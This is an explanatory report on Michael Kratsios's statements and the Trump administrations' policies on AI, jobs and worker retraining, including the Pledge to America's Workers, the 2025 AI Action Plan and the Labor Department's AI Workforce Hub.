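# Michael Kratsios on AI, jobs and retraining

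## What did Kratsios say and do about AI and jobs in the first Trump administration?

Michael Kratsios is an American technology official who has helped set federal policy on artificial intelligence under both Donald Trump presidencies. He now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. He has spoken about AI and employment since 2018. Broadly, he expects AI to make workers more productive and create new industries, and he sees training as the way to help people through the change.

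Kratsios came to government from venture capital. In Worth's *How the U.S. Can Stay Ahead in Tech*, an interview from late 2018, he said he had spent almost seven years in Silicon Valley with the investor Peter Thiel, where he saw young companies run into government obstacles. He joined the White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and became chief technology officer in 2019, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). During the first term he also served as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. After Trump left office in 2021, he became managing director of Scale AI, a data management company. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP's director on 25 March 2025, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026).

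OSTP has little direct power over the labour market. In the Worth interview Kratsios called the White House "a convener for all the agencies" that do research. The office can signal priorities, as it did in August 2017, when he and Mick Mulvaney, then head of the Office of Management and Budget, wrote joint guidance telling agencies which research to favour in their budgets. It can also draft strategies, such as a five-year plan for science education. But it does not control agency budgets, run job centres or approve apprenticeships. Job centres and apprenticeships fall mostly to the Labor Department and the states, and student aid to the Education Department and Congress. So when Kratsios talks about help for workers, he is usually describing programmes that OSTP does not run.

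Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the tasks that make it up, to a machine. Retraining, which officials often call "reskilling", prepares a person for a different job, as when a bookkeeper trains to become an electrician. Upskilling adds skills for the job a person already has, as when a bookkeeper learns to check the output of accounting software. The first-term programmes mixed retraining and upskilling, which makes their numbers hard to interpret.

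### The summit speech of May 2018

On 10 May 2018 Kratsios hosted the Trump administration's first summit on AI, with more than a hundred officials, academics and executives. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had no director at the time, and GeekWire described Kratsios as the person in charge of the office. OSTP's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) includes his speech.

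Kratsios began his remarks on labour by saying that AI held "the promise of great benefits for American workers." He said it could make work safer, raise productivity and create industries that nobody could yet imagine. But he conceded that "to a certain degree job displacement is inevitable," and said the country could not "sit idle, hoping eventually the market will sort it out." Americans would have to adapt, he said, as they always had.

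This was a change of tone for the administration. A year earlier, the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had dismissed the issue as so distant that it was "not even on my radar screen", a contrast O'Brien (2018) drew in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, his Associated Press report on the summit. OSTP's summary went somewhat further than Kratsios had, listing among the takeaways from the discussions that many existing occupations "will significantly change or become obsolete". This is the wording of an official document, not Kratsios's own forecast.

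What did he propose to do about it? He named these measures:

- a 2017 executive order to promote "industry-recognized" apprenticeships, in which employers and trade groups would have more say over standards than in the Labor Department's registered programmes;
- a proposal to open Pell grants, the federal grants for students from poorer families, to workers taking short retraining courses;
- wider broadband access, especially in rural areas, so that more people could study online;
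- at least $200 million a year in federal grants for computer science and other STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), to which companies had added $300 million.

Only the Pell proposal was aimed directly at people in mid-career who need a new occupation, and it had not been adopted. Money for school computer science helps the next generation of workers but does much less for a fifty-year-old who has lost a job. Bloomberg's report of the speech described the old worry that AI will destroy jobs without creating replacements in the same places or for people with similar skills. Kratsios presented the STEM grants as a way both "to ease the transition for workers" and to supply industries short of talent, which are different problems. With unemployment at 3.9 per cent and, by his count, more than 500,000 computing jobs open, the talent shortage was the more pressing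 problem in 2018. MIT Technology Review's *The White House says a new AI task force will protect workers* called the measures relatively small steps and reported experts' doubts about how easily displaced workers could retrain for high-tech jobs.

Kratsios's example of renewal was Robotics Row in Pittsburgh, where dozens of organisations had moved into an old industrial district. He said they employed "hundreds of people", including bookkeepers and administrators as well as engineers. New technology did bring new work there, though hundreds of jobs is a small number for a city that had lost its factories. In the same speech, he counted job displacement as a benefit when he praised a federal pilot that used AI to predict whether companies would comply with regulations, because it would save money by "greatly reducing the need for Federal auditors".

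Kratsios's refusal to wait for the market is also in some tension with the rest of the speech, which largely argued for leaving the market alone. He said that often the most significant thing government could do was "to get out of the way". He seems to have meant that government should stay out of companies' decisions about which technology to build and how to use it, and then help people adapt afterwards. This would reconcile the two positions, but it relies heavily on that help.

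The only new institution Kratsios announced was a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Its charter, which he signed, was about research, although MIT Technology Review's headline described the committee as protecting workers. Its members were the heads of science agencies and defence, intelligence and budget officials. The Labor and Education Departments had no seats, although the co-chairs could invite other departments. The charter mentioned employment only when it referred to "job creation" and to supporting "a technical national AI workforce", meaning the people who build AI.

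At an industry event that July, Kratsios listed analysis of AI's impact on the workforce among the things that would let the country benefit from the technology, Diplomatic Courier reported. Soon afterward, another part of the White House started a much larger campaign.

### The Pledge to America's Workers

On 19 July 2018 President Trump launched the Pledge to America's Workers, a campaign in which companies promised training and job opportunities. His daughter and adviser Ivanka Trump had led the Domestic Policy Council in developing it, according to Axios' *New Trump pledge aims to help workers worried about jobs*. Part of the inspiration was the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away more than half of their wealth. Axios described a key goal as preventing layoffs by retraining workers for the data jobs appearing in their current workplaces.

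The same day, the president signed *Executive Order 13845* (2018), which set up two bodies. The National Council for the American Worker, made up of senior officials, had to meet at least once a quarter and recommend a national training strategy. Within 180 days it also had to plan an awareness campaign, find ways to recognise companies that trained workers well, and examine whether existing public and private spending on skills was effective. The American Workforce Policy Advisory Board, with up to 25 unpaid members from outside the federal government, would advise the council. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and Ivanka Trump co-chaired the board and launched it in March 2019. Its members included the chief executives of Apple and Walmart, two state governors and the president of a federation of building trades unions.

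The order listed automation and AI among the forces changing the economy, but it was meant to solve a "skills crisis" of more than 6.7 million unfilled jobs. Neither body could require employers to do anything.

Each signatory to the Pledge promised a number of "opportunities" over five years. Almost any kind of training could count, including apprenticeships, internships, on-the-job instruction, college courses and online learning. The White House added these numbers together, so the total counted training opportunities rather than jobs or people. A two-week course for a shop assistant and a full apprenticeship each added one to the total, and one worker could account for several.

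The number of training opportunities pledged grew quickly. At the first anniversary event, the president said his daughter had originally been looking for 500,000, according to the White House's *Remarks at the Pledge to America's Workers First Anniversary Celebration* (2019). Chief Talent Officer's *Organizations Respond to Trump’s Pledge to America’s Workers* puts the figure at launch at 3.8 million or more. The total was 6.3 million on 31 October 2018 and 12 million, from 300 companies, on 25 July 2019. By November 2019 the president was citing 14 million from 367 employers and calling them jobs his daughter had created. The Hill's *Trump falsely claims Ivanka ‘created 14 million jobs’* corrected this, explaining that the programme offered training. The final tally, which the White House posted some time after September 2020, was 16,438,805 opportunities from more than 460 organisations.

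Four of those organisations (the National Association of Manufacturers, Walmart, Salesforce and the electronics association IPC) supplied about a quarter of the total. At the low end, a business called The Spicy Olive promised two. The list includes both trade associations and individual firms, some of which may be their members, and it doesn't show whether anyone removed any overlap.

CNN (2018) asked many of the largest signatories about their pledges and found that the October figure was mostly a tally of training they had already planned. The Associated General Contractors, which pledged 172,500 opportunities, would have taken every step without the Pledge. Associated Builders and Contractors promised 500,000 over five years, but CNN reported that its members normally trained about that many people each year. In September 2020 the association received one of the first presidential awards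 for excellence under the Pledge. Walmart's pledge of one million roughly matched its pace since 2016. When asked why it called all the opportunities new, the White House said it had not wanted to exclude companies that already had programmes.

Some promises did go beyond existing plans. IPC typically certified about 55,000 people a year, so its promise of a million over five years meant a large increase, though its president told CNN that some of the growth would have come anyway. Apple described its 10,000 places as additional. Lockheed Martin reported meeting 23 per cent of its five-year promise after about a year, slightly ahead of schedule, through a mix of existing and expanded programmes. The Apple and Lockheed details come from *Ivanka Trump's Jobs Effort Opens White House Doors for Companies* (2019), a Bloomberg report from that August republished by IndustryWeek. It also found that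 the Pledge set few standards, had no federal funding and carried no penalty for falling short. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the White House vetted pledges before accepting them, but this could not check whether companies kept them.

VOA's *AP Fact Check* (2019) noted that US public spending on job training was 0.03 per cent of gross domestic product, a smaller share than in any other OECD member except Japan and Mexico, and that the administration had proposed cuts. Congress had not agreed to them when CNN reported on the Pledge. The AP credited the administration with a 10 per cent rise in registered apprentices in a year, to 585,026. The president, who saw employers as the better trainers, said at the anniversary event that governments "really don't have a clue as to what they're doing".

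The most telling criticism came from the workforce board's own working group on employer training. In September 2019, fourteen months into the Pledge, the group wrote in the Commerce Department's *Measuring and Encouraging Employer-led Training Investments* (2019) that there was "a lack of consistent data" on such training, both on company balance sheets and in federal statistics, and that its impacts were "still not fully understood". The group's first recommendation was to expand the Pledge and improve its website. But a count of promises cannot show whether people work and earn more after training, which is what evaluations of training measure.

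### How close was Kratsios to the worker programmes?

On the available evidence, Kratsios was not very involved in the council. The executive order gave it four co-chairs: the secretaries of commerce and labor, the president's domestic policy assistant, and the adviser overseeing the Office of Economic Initiatives, who was Ivanka Trump. Ten other officials had seats, including the director of OSTP, and members could send a designee. Kratsios was running OSTP in May 2018 without being its director, so he may have held the seat or chosen a colleague to fill it, but neither the order nor the White House's pages about the council show that he attended a meeting. He was not on the workforce board.

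The stronger connection is on the administration's AI website, now in the White House archive, which had a section called "AI for the American Worker" that included the council, the board and the Pledge. The administration thus presented the Pledge as part of its answer to what AI would do to jobs, and Kratsios was the official who most often spoke for AI policy. The same page has a photograph of him with Ivanka Trump in June 2018, but it was taken at a summit on STEM education, three weeks before the Pledge began.

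There is no known statement by Kratsios about the Pledge, so his link to it is institutional. His office had a seat on the council, and the programme was presented as part of his policy area. It would be wrong to credit him with the 16 million opportunities or to blame him for how the White House counted them. He was much more directly involved in a later campaign. In 2025 he chaired the task force on AI education and publicly invited organisations to join a youth pledge (White House, 2025).

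### The 2019 order and the "fourth pillar"

The policy Kratsios presented as part of his own field was the American AI Initiative, which the president launched by executive order on 11 February 2019. That day, WIRED published an op-ed that the White House republished without a byline as *Why the U.S. Needs a Strategy for AI* (2019). The op-ed opened with the federal commission that studied automation in 1964, and argued that technology had brought prosperity because an earlier generation "met the challenge head on".

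The order's provisions for workers were modest. According to the White House's AI website, it called on agencies to prioritise fellowships and training programmes that help Americans gain AI-relevant skills, through apprenticeships, skills programmes and education in computer science and other STEM subjects. It worked largely by steering existing programmes. Many of those listed on the website were for students and researchers, including graduate fellowships at the National Science Foundation, postdoctoral posts at the federal standards institute and a computational science fellowship at the Energy Department. The closest to help for people without university degrees was a National Science Foundation programme for educating technicians, with $66 million in grants for the 2019 fiscal year. These programmes offered little to workers who lost their jobs to automation unless they were ready to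 train for a technical occupation.

Kratsios explained the initiative on 10 September 2019 at a Washington forum held by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The published text, *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum* (2019), lists five pillars, the fourth of which is "the American worker". Under that pillar, federal agencies would favour AI in their grants and fellowships, and Americans would gain relevant skills through apprenticeships, workforce training and STEM education. "AI will support the jobs of the future," he said. He placed AI in a line of inventions, from the plough to the internet, that had "lifted Americans up".

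Kratsios repeated the 2018 summit's themes of apprenticeships and STEM education, but this time he did not mention workers losing jobs to AI. He did not mention the Pledge either, although it had passed 12 million promises that summer. He gave far more time to a new count of federal spending on AI research, which came to nearly $1 billion outside defence. The forum was about how America could keep its lead in a global race, so the omission may owe more to the occasion than to a change of mind. Nothing he said withdrew the concession he had made sixteen months earlier.

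## What does the 2025 AI Action Plan promise workers, and what has been delivered?

On 23 July 2025 the White House published a national strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Kratsios signed it along with David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and the president's national security assistant. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, names the three as the authors. But Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter post by someone who worked on the document, describes months of research and writing across the federal government. The plan therefore shows what Kratsios was willing to sign, but not which sentences he wrote. His office coordinates the agencies that are carrying out the plan.

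The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states that "The Trump Administration supports a worker-first AI agenda." Its introduction also calls American workers "central" to AI policy and promises that AI will complement their work. Kratsios's launch-day statement was vaguer. He said the plan would ensure "that American workers and families thrive in the AI era", according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Issues AI Action Plan*.

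The plan does not define "worker-first", so readers have to infer its meaning from the measures. The plan says AI will raise productivity and create new industries, but will also change work in every occupation, "demanding a serious workforce response". It refers several times to displacement, which Kratsios had left out of his 2019 speech. It proposes teaching people AI skills, retraining those who lose their jobs and collecting better data. "Worker-first" therefore means that workers are to get training, but no new rights at work.

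### The measures and the powers behind them

The table lists the lead agencies and tools for each measure, as given in AGORA's copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy documents.

| Measure | Lead agencies | Legal or funding tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI skills in education and job training | Labor, Education, Commerce, National Science Foundation | Priority within existing education and workforce funding |
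| Tax-free AI training from employers | Treasury | Guidance on Section 132 of the tax code |
| Rapid retraining for displaced workers | Labor | Discretionary funds, "where appropriate", and guidance on states' Rapid Response money |
| Pilots of new approaches | Labor, Commerce | Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act; Public Works and Economic Development Act |
| Labour-market data | Bureau of Labor Statistics, Census Bureau, Bureau of Economic Analysis | Data they already collect, including a business survey that tracks AI adoption |
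| AI Workforce Hub | Labor | None named |
| Training for infrastructure trades | Labor, Commerce, Education, Energy, National Science Foundation | Voluntary skill frameworks, training designed with employers, Registered Apprenticeships |

The tax measure would do more for upskilling than for retraining. Section 132 lets employers provide certain benefits to employees tax-free. It generally covers training only for an employee's current job, so it could help a firm that teaches its accountants to use AI, but not an accountant it has already laid off.

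The retraining measure comes closest to the help Kratsios talked about in 2018. Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, states can spend money on "dislocated workers", roughly people who have lost a job and are unlikely to return to the same line of work. The plan would have the Labor Department help states identify such people in industries that AI is changing. States also have Rapid Response funds, which they normally use when an employer announces a closure or a mass layoff. New guidance would explain how to use them earlier, for people whose jobs are at risk. The plan does not set a funding amount for any of this.

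The AI Action Plan has a section on training for the building trades. Data centres and power plants need electricians and heating and cooling technicians, and the plan calls on the Labor and Commerce Departments to identify the occupations in shortest supply. Employers would then help design courses that lead directly to jobs. The Labor Department would make it simpler to register an apprenticeship, and the Energy Department would expand training at its national laboratories. Other measures would introduce middle and high school pupils to these trades.

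Kratsios strongly emphasised this part. At a Senate hearing on 10 September 2025 (transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026), Senator Bernie Moreno asked how the country would attract the best researchers to develop AI. Kratsios answered by describing programmes to "train and reskill Americans in the trades". These could help a displaced office worker who is willing to become an electrician, but they exist to fill a labour shortage and would be needed even if AI displaced nobody.

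All of these measures appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". Kratsios told the senators that the plan was "a set of recommended policy actions" and that he had no control over the agencies' budgets. According to Hyperdimensional, agencies could take these steps within one to three years using money and legal powers they already had. They could therefore start without waiting for Congress. But unless Congress adds money, any money for AI training has to come out of other training.

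Some parts of the plan got immediate legal backing. On the day of its release, the president signed three executive orders, which bind federal agencies, on ideological bias in the AI that government buys, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. None was about workers, although two orders from the previous April covered AI education and the skilled trades. Congress had also just provided new money for AI. In a letter to the committee, an industry coalition put it at $515 million, all of it for AI systems at the Energy and Defense Departments and the nuclear security agency.

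### Grants and apprentices

After the hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked Kratsios in writing what progress the workforce programmes had made. He cited two sets of Labor Department grants. One was at least $30 million for an Industry-Driven Skills Training Fund to train people for jobs in AI and other high-demand fields. The other was nearly $84 million to help the 50 states expand Registered Apprenticeships, or about $1.7 million per state. Unlike most of the plan, these programmes came with funding. Kratsios did not describe either set of grants as intended for people displaced by AI.

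He also said that by August 2025 the Labor Department had identified more than 120 apprenticeship programmes centred on AI, with about 2,000 apprentices, and over 350,000 more apprentices in programmes related to AI infrastructure. The whole country had fewer than 600,000 registered apprentices in 2019, so the 350,000 almost certainly include a great many ordinary building-trades apprentices. Very few of them can have started because of the plan, since the count came within about a month of its release.

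Kratsios told the Senate about the administration's main target, the labor secretary's "big commitment to do a million new apprenticeships in this term". The 350,000 he cited is the number of people in training at one moment, many of whom began before the term did. It therefore does not measure progress toward the target, which he described as new apprenticeships over four years. He gave no count of new starts.

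In 2026 the Department of Labor published an AI literacy framework, with five content areas and seven principles for teaching them. In April it sought a contractor to help add AI skills to apprenticeships across the country, and it opened a website for organisations that want to develop such programmes. The largest sum is to come from the National Science Foundation. When the department signed an agreement with the foundation on AI training, it said the foundation would make up to $224 million available for a programme called TechAccess: AI-Ready America. The programme is meant to give workers and businesses access to AI tools and training, partly through coordination hubs in the states. Most of these steps are preparation for training, and they give little indication of how many people have completed any.

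### The AI Workforce Hub

Under the plan, the Hub was to regularly analyze AI's effects on jobs, develop scenarios for different levels of impact, and advise workforce and education policymakers. There was a good case for the Hub, because governments cannot direct retraining money to the right places if they don't know which jobs are disappearing.

The Hub has been slow to arrive. In November 2025 Keith Sonderling, then deputy labor secretary and later acting secretary, said in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* that the Labor Department would launch it in January. But in late April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer was still promising a launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Sonderling thought the greatest challenge from AI would probably be the speed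 of change, not job loss, which makes timely data all the more important.

That August, Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reported that the department had made data-sharing deals with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* web page now lists 41 founding partners that have promised data and insights. It quotes Kratsios calling the Hub the administration's "most ambitious effort to understand how AI is reshaping the American economy". The page says the Hub "will be" a research and development lab, and contains no analysis of jobs, wages or displacement.

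Sonderling explained the choice of partners by saying "The government doesn't have the data," according to HR Brew's *DOL to tap Big Tech and others for AI workplace data*. That seems fair, since AI developers can see what people use their products for, and job sites such as Indeed and LinkedIn can see openings disappear well before official surveys record it. The 41 partners also include Walmart, PepsiCo and several companies that sell payroll and personnel software, but no trade union. Some of these firms have a stake in the findings, because a company that sells AI to employers would rather not supply evidence that its product eliminates jobs. The Hub will need to publish its methods, and preferably its data, if outsiders are to trust the results.

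In November 2026 *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a paper from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, argued that uncertainty about the pace of job losses was "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. The plan's supporters could point out that it never made retraining wait for the Hub. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favours targeted and adaptive policy over sweeping intervention, and the plan's pilots at least attempt that. But adaptive policy needs evidence to respond to, and the Hub was meant to be the main source of that evidence.

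### The education task force and the youth pledge

Kratsios has a more direct role in AI education than in any of the Labor Department's programmes. The April 2025 order on AI education set up a White House task force, which he chairs. The First Lady, Melania Trump, hosted its second meeting in early September. Kratsios told senators that the aim was to teach pupils how AI works and where it fails, more than to show them how to do homework with it.

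When Senator Ted Budd asked at the hearing what progress agencies had made on the plan, Kratsios mentioned the task force and said efforts on "retraining" and school education were "very much in progress". Retraining is separate from school education, which, like the school grants he promoted in 2018, does little for adults who lose their jobs.

The task force's work comes with a Pledge to America's Youth, in which organisations promise to support AI education. Like the first-term Pledge to America's Workers, it is voluntary. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, his prepared testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 January, Kratsios (2026) reported that more than 250 companies had signed and committed "hundreds of millions of dollars". He did not say how much they had spent or how many pupils they had reached.

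Kratsios said very little about workers in the rest of that testimony. He named the plan's three main priorities as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He mentioned "workforce development" once, in a sentence that repeated his Senate statement almost word for word. He did not mention the Hub, which Sonderling had promised for that same month. In the workforce section of its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to build AI training into existing education and job programmes, including apprenticeships, and to expand federal research on how AI changes the tasks people do. Like the plan, the framework emphasised adapting existing programmes.

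### Training without a say

Labour critics object that all of this begins too late, after employers have made their decisions. Henry Wu's *Trump's AI Plan Promises Jobs, Not A Seat at the Table* (2025) points out that the plan gives workers no part in deciding how employers use AI or who shares in the gains. Wu argues that it treats the effects of AI as "something to measure, not as something that workers can shape". He would extend bargaining rights to cover decisions to introduce AI, protect employees who report its misuse, and require employers to disclose how they use algorithms at work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) cites lawyers who noticed that the plan does not mention discrimination, pay or other legal problems that AI can cause in the workplace, which the Biden administration had tried to address.

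Kratsios's best available reply is his general view of regulation. He told Senator John Hickenlooper that AI rules should be specific to each use and sector, and that existing regulators should update their own. On this view, employment law doesn't belong in a general AI plan. The laws on discrimination, wages and collective bargaining still apply when an employer uses software, and unions can already negotiate over AI, as Hollywood's writers and actors have done. New duties might also slow the adoption of AI, which the signatories thought was already too slow in large organisations.

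This is less convincing because the plan also puts pressure on the states, where much of the new activity is, rather than simply leaving the matter to others. It directs agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funds where state rules might make them less effective. Wu mentions that unions support a California bill on automated management, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Such a law might count against California. The plan exempts "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive, but when Senator Gary Peters asked who would decide what was prudent, Kratsios said only that it was up to the agencies. A state therefore can't be sure that giving workers more say over AI won't cost it federal money.

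### Were the training agencies being cut?

Senator Jacky Rosen raised a different problem at the September hearing, saying that the country could not "rebuild the workforce" while the administration was getting rid of the very agencies meant to help. She then moved on to hate speech in AI models, so Kratsios did not have to answer this point.

She had good grounds for saying so. In March 2025 the president had told his education secretary to begin closing the Education Department, which has a leading role in several of the plan's measures. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed merging many of the Labor Department's training programmes into a single grant to the states and cutting their funding by $1.64 billion. The two sets of grants that Kratsios cited come to about 7 per cent of that cut. At the same hearing, Senator Tammy Baldwin said that the administration had cancelled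 more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants. Those grants were for science and not necessarily for job training, but the plan also relies on the foundation.

Rosen was right about what the administration wanted to cut, but the cut to training in its budget request did not go through as written. The administration argued that a single grant would let states spend the money where they needed it, but Congress did not adopt the merger in its 2026 appropriations. The tax and spending law of July 2025 also opened Pell grants to short job-training courses, which Kratsios had asked for in 2018.

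Cantwell asked Kratsios whether current programmes and funding were sufficient. He did not confirm that they were, but wrote back that targeted federal programmes "can help meet the growing workforce demands" of AI infrastructure and that the plan recommended refocusing existing ones.

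## Why does Kratsios expect AI to complement workers, and does the evidence agree?

The White House's AI Action Plan, which Kratsios signed with Sacks and Rubio, makes the claim most plainly. It states in its introduction that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". In his own remarks, Kratsios has also been optimistic, but less categorical.

AI complements workers when it raises the value of their labour or the demand for it, and substitutes for them when it lowers either. The same tool can do both, as when translation software lets an experienced translator take on twice as many contracts while the agency stops hiring beginners. So the plan's sentence can't be true of every worker, and the signatories seem to have known this, since later passages in AGORA's copy mention both "AI-related job displacement" and "shifting skill requirements for entry-level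 roles". The sentence makes more sense as a forecast about workers as a whole.

The other signatories have described AI's effect on jobs differently. Sacks said people would lose their jobs "to someone who knows how to do AI better" rather than to AI itself, according to Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to a giant wave of unemployment*. Rubio has warned that the effect on white-collar jobs could in time "destabilise societies", as IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Warns AI Destruction of White-Collar Careers* reported. President Trump expects AI both to kill jobs and to create many, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026).

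### Kratsios's own reasons

Kratsios gave his fullest answer on 30 July 2025, a week after the plan's release, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS published the transcript as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). His interviewer, Gregory Allen, said people outside Washington and Silicon Valley mostly wanted to know what AI meant for their jobs and families. Allen asked what the plan would do.

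Kratsios first pointed to the "intense amount of new labor" needed to build AI's infrastructure. The head of a company helping to build Stargate, a huge data-centre project in Texas, had told him that the company could not find enough electricians and was flying them in from over 40 states. Kratsios also said that small businesses struggle to recruit reliable staff, and that AI gives "incredible leverage" to the people they already have, which helps the business grow. Finally, he said that doctors, lawyers and everyone else would use AI at work, so the government had a responsibility to prepare young people for it at school.

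Only the point about small businesses is an argument that AI complements the people who use it. The shortage of electricians comes from the construction boom, and lessons in AI may help pupils compete for jobs but don't determine how many jobs there will be. Even the small-business point involves substitution, since a shop that buys accounting software because it can't find a bookkeeper is using the software in place of one. This harms nobody if there were no applicants, but shops that already employ a bookkeeper could buy the same software to replace them.

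In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, in May 2026, the CNBC correspondent Julia Boorstin mentioned recent layoffs at Meta, Amazon and Oracle and asked Kratsios how he was advising the president. He pointed to the Labor Department's apprenticeship and reskilling programmes. He hoped companies would do "a much better job" of retraining their own workers, and thought they would not necessarily cut jobs and never hire again. He also returned to small business, saying that AI made it easy for "one- or two-man teams" to do things that used to look much harder. That helps founders, but if a new company needs two people where it once needed ten, the country needs five times as many new companies to employ the same number.

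Boorstin then asked whether AI layoffs at larger companies would affect the unemployment figures. Kratsios replied that he was "not a labor economist" and could not speak to that generally, but that he was "very optimistic about the resilience of the American workforce". He said the economy had come through the Industrial Revolution and other disruptions, and each time Americans had created industries nobody had imagined.

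His answer was candid but awkward for someone in his position. Moments later he defined winning the AI race as "adoption, adoption, adoption". If the government wants businesses to adopt AI as widely as possible, the effect of adoption on employment is a central question for its policy.

### When higher productivity creates jobs

Kratsios's argument depends on more than higher productivity. Suppose that 100 people prepare tax returns and AI raises the output of each by 25 per cent. Each return then takes 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the labour it took before. If wages stay fixed and employers pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 20 per cent.

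The effect on the 100 jobs depends on how many more returns people buy at the lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1 per cent fall in price. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, sales are multiplied by 0.8 to the power −*e*. Multiplying the result by 0.8, to account for the labour needed for each return, gives the factor by which employment changes.

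| Elasticity of demand | Output (was 100) | Jobs (were 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

So the same tool, with the same effect on productivity, can destroy 11 jobs or create 25. Tax returns are probably near the top of the table, since few people need more than one. Custom software may be nearer the bottom, because many small firms would buy it if it cost less.

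The assumptions are fairly favourable to Kratsios. If the firms keep the saving as profit, prices and sales do not change and 80 jobs remain. If wages are only half of the firms' costs and their other costs do not change, the price falls by just 10 per cent, and even an elasticity of 2 leaves about 99 jobs. But holding wages fixed excludes one benefit of complementarity, that more productive workers may earn more.

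Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued both sides. In May 2025 he warned that half of all entry-level office jobs might disappear within one to five years, with unemployment reaching 10 to 20 per cent. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he has since appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of a resource may rise when people use it more efficiently. Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 per cent. But each worker could then complete ten times as many tasks, so everyone keeps a job only if demand grows tenfold.

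Jobs can also appear elsewhere. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend about 11 per cent less on tax returns in total and can spend the difference on something else. This may well create as many jobs as the tax firms cut. But the new jobs may be in another state, require a licence or pay less. A tax preparer in Ohio, for example, is unlikely to be able to fill an electrician's job in Texas next month. According to Goldman Sachs research covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, AI displacement harms workers aged 35 and older the most, and their job searches are about five weeks longer.

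### How far history helps

Kratsios is right that economies have recovered from every earlier wave of mechanisation. Jacob Helberg, another White House adviser, made the same argument in September 2025 but drew a harsher conclusion. In Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers*, he said people were more resourceful than was assumed by those who thought government must "hold the hands" of every displaced person. Kratsios has never gone that far. In 2018 he called some displacement "inevitable" and said the country could not just wait for the market.

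But total employment can recover without the old jobs coming back. The share of Americans in routine occupations, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not climb back after each one. The economy added other jobs, as Kratsios points out, but people who had been clerks still had to find them.

AI might break the pattern if it can do most tasks, including most of those in industries that do not exist yet. Earlier machines did a limited range of tasks. A power loom could weave but could not keep the mill's accounts, so when cheap cloth made the economy richer, the growing industries had to hire people. With AI that can do most tasks, new industries would still appear, but they could expand by buying more computing power instead of hiring. We can't tell from past recoveries whether this will happen, because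 no earlier technology could do both the old work and the new.

Economists reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, computing power would be limited, so it would make economic sense to use it where AI's advantage was greatest and leave the rest to humans. This gives a reason to expect that people will have work, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay as much as their old jobs did.

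The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that AI is about to eliminate large amounts of white-collar work. He compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat, the core tasks, shrinks while the bun, the checking and supervising, grows. If he is right, AI is closer to the loom than to the imagined system that does most tasks, and Kratsios's history is a much better guide to its effect on jobs. It is unclear how long people will remain better than AI at checking.

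### Jobs from the build-out

Kratsios's point about electricians has the strongest support. In December 2026, Goldman's economists estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction, up from 212,000 in June, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs in November, when total payrolls shrank.

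The 319,000 figure is an estimate of how far employment has risen above its trend, so the particular workers cannot be identified. It is about 0.2 per cent of all payroll jobs, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. Political opposition may end some of it sooner. In the 2026 elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centres went against development, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

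Goldman also counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Subtracting these from the jobs gained does not give a net gain of 111,000, because the two figures measure different things. The layoff count leaves out vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway and preferred to blame on technology.

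Even so, the count is small. Over three and a half years, it comes to about an eighth of the layoffs that American employers made in September 2026 alone. It has also grown unevenly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. Goldman's own modelling, which tries to include jobs that employers never fill, put the net drag in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

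### Small firms and the workers who use AI

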